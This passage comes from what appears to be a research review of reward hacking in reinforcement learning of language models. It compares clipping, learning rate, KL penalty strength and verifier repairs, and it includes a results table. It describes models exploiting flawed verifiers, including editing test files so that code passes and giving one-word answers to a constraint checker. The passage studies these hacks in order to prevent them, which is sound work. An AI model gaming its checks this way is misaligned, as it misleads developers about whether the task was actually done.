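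None of these four studies varies the clip bounds or an entropy term while training on a hackable reward, so they can't show whether clip-higher makes hacking more common than a symmetric clip does, or whether an entropy floor slows hacking.

Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch in the GSM8K runs. Clipping has no effect in that setting, so the 1.5B model would have fallen to 1.9% under any clip bounds. The runs don't show how clipping affects hacking when the trainer reuses a batch many times.

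The closest evidence on how slower policy changes affect reward hacking comes from varying the learning rate. In Li and colleagues' experiments with the Adam optimiser, where each multiplication problem had its own accepted wrong answer, hacking decreased in every run at the three lowest learning rates and increased in every run at the two highest. A tight clip also slows policy changes, but it acts only on tokens whose probabilities have already changed, so the two methods are only roughly comparable.

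Arunkumar and colleagues report a benefit from gradient clipping, which caps the length of the whole gradient. With this cap, the run with 15% misreading ended at 0.678, compared with 0.083 under an earlier recipe without it. But the earlier recipe also used twice the learning rate and half as many responses per prompt, and one seed collapsed even with the exact reward. The difference is therefore evidence more about unstable training than about reward hacking.

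### Do verifiable rewards make an anchor unnecessary?

The argument for dropping the KL penalty depends on a verifier leaving little to exploit. The table orders the comparisons roughly from the least to the most exploitable reward and shows how a stronger KL penalty changed the true objective.

| Reward | Change in β | Effect on the true objective |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mathematics check with format points, 1.5B | 0 to 0.05 | −0.5 points of accuracy |
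| Exact mathematics check with format points, 0.5B | 0 to 0.05 | −7.9 points of accuracy |
| One accepted wrong answer per problem, all different | 0 to 0.3 | −15.7 points of accuracy |
| Constraint check that ignores the request | 0.001 to 0.05 | +1.8 in quality, −18.4 points of constraint satisfaction |
| Weak judge, 0.5B | 0 to 0.05 | +3.5 points of accuracy |
| Weak judge, 1.5B | 0 to 0.05 | +53.6 points of accuracy |

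Training on mathematics with an exact answer check did not require an anchor. The KL penalty did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it substantially. An anchor was also unnecessary with a verifier that had known errors, when each error applied to only one problem and training on the other problems discouraged exploiting it.

The claim does not hold for all "verifiable rewards". The constraint checker is a program that checks constraints without error, yet training against it still produced one-word answers. Reward hacking depends on whether a response can pass the check while failing at the task, and on whether such responses are easier to find than good ones. Results from exact mathematics checks also don't justify setting β to zero on prompts where a language model judges the responses, as some reasoning recipes do.

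These results also don't support restoring the tiny KL penalties that some recipes, such as NVIDIA's, retain. The penalty that rescued the run with the weak judge had β = 0.05, while severe hacking persisted in the instruction-following runs at β = 0.001. A penalty strong enough to matter can also prevent most of the learning, as it did for Qwen3-1.7B.

Evidence from code is harder to place in this order. Li and colleagues discuss two studies from 2026 that seem to conflict. Zhang compared leaky test suites with hardened ones and found signs that a trained model's wrong programs were ones its base model already wrote. Khalifa and colleagues found that fine-tuning data with about 1% hacking examples was enough for reinforcement learning to amplify the hack. Li and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the leaks in Zhang's tests are specific to each task, while the hack in Khalifa's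 study, editing the test file, works on every problem. They haven't tested this explanation on the language models involved, and the contrast doesn't show what a KL penalty would have changed in either study.

Improving the verifier can help more than restraining the policy, if the developer fixes the right errors. In another experiment, Li and colleagues made the multiplication verifier accept two wrong answers on each problem, one that was the same for every problem and one that varied. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing the shared wrong answer led to 98.7% accuracy after training, while removing the varying ones led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so a developer watching the reward would have had no reason to suspect that one repair was much worse.
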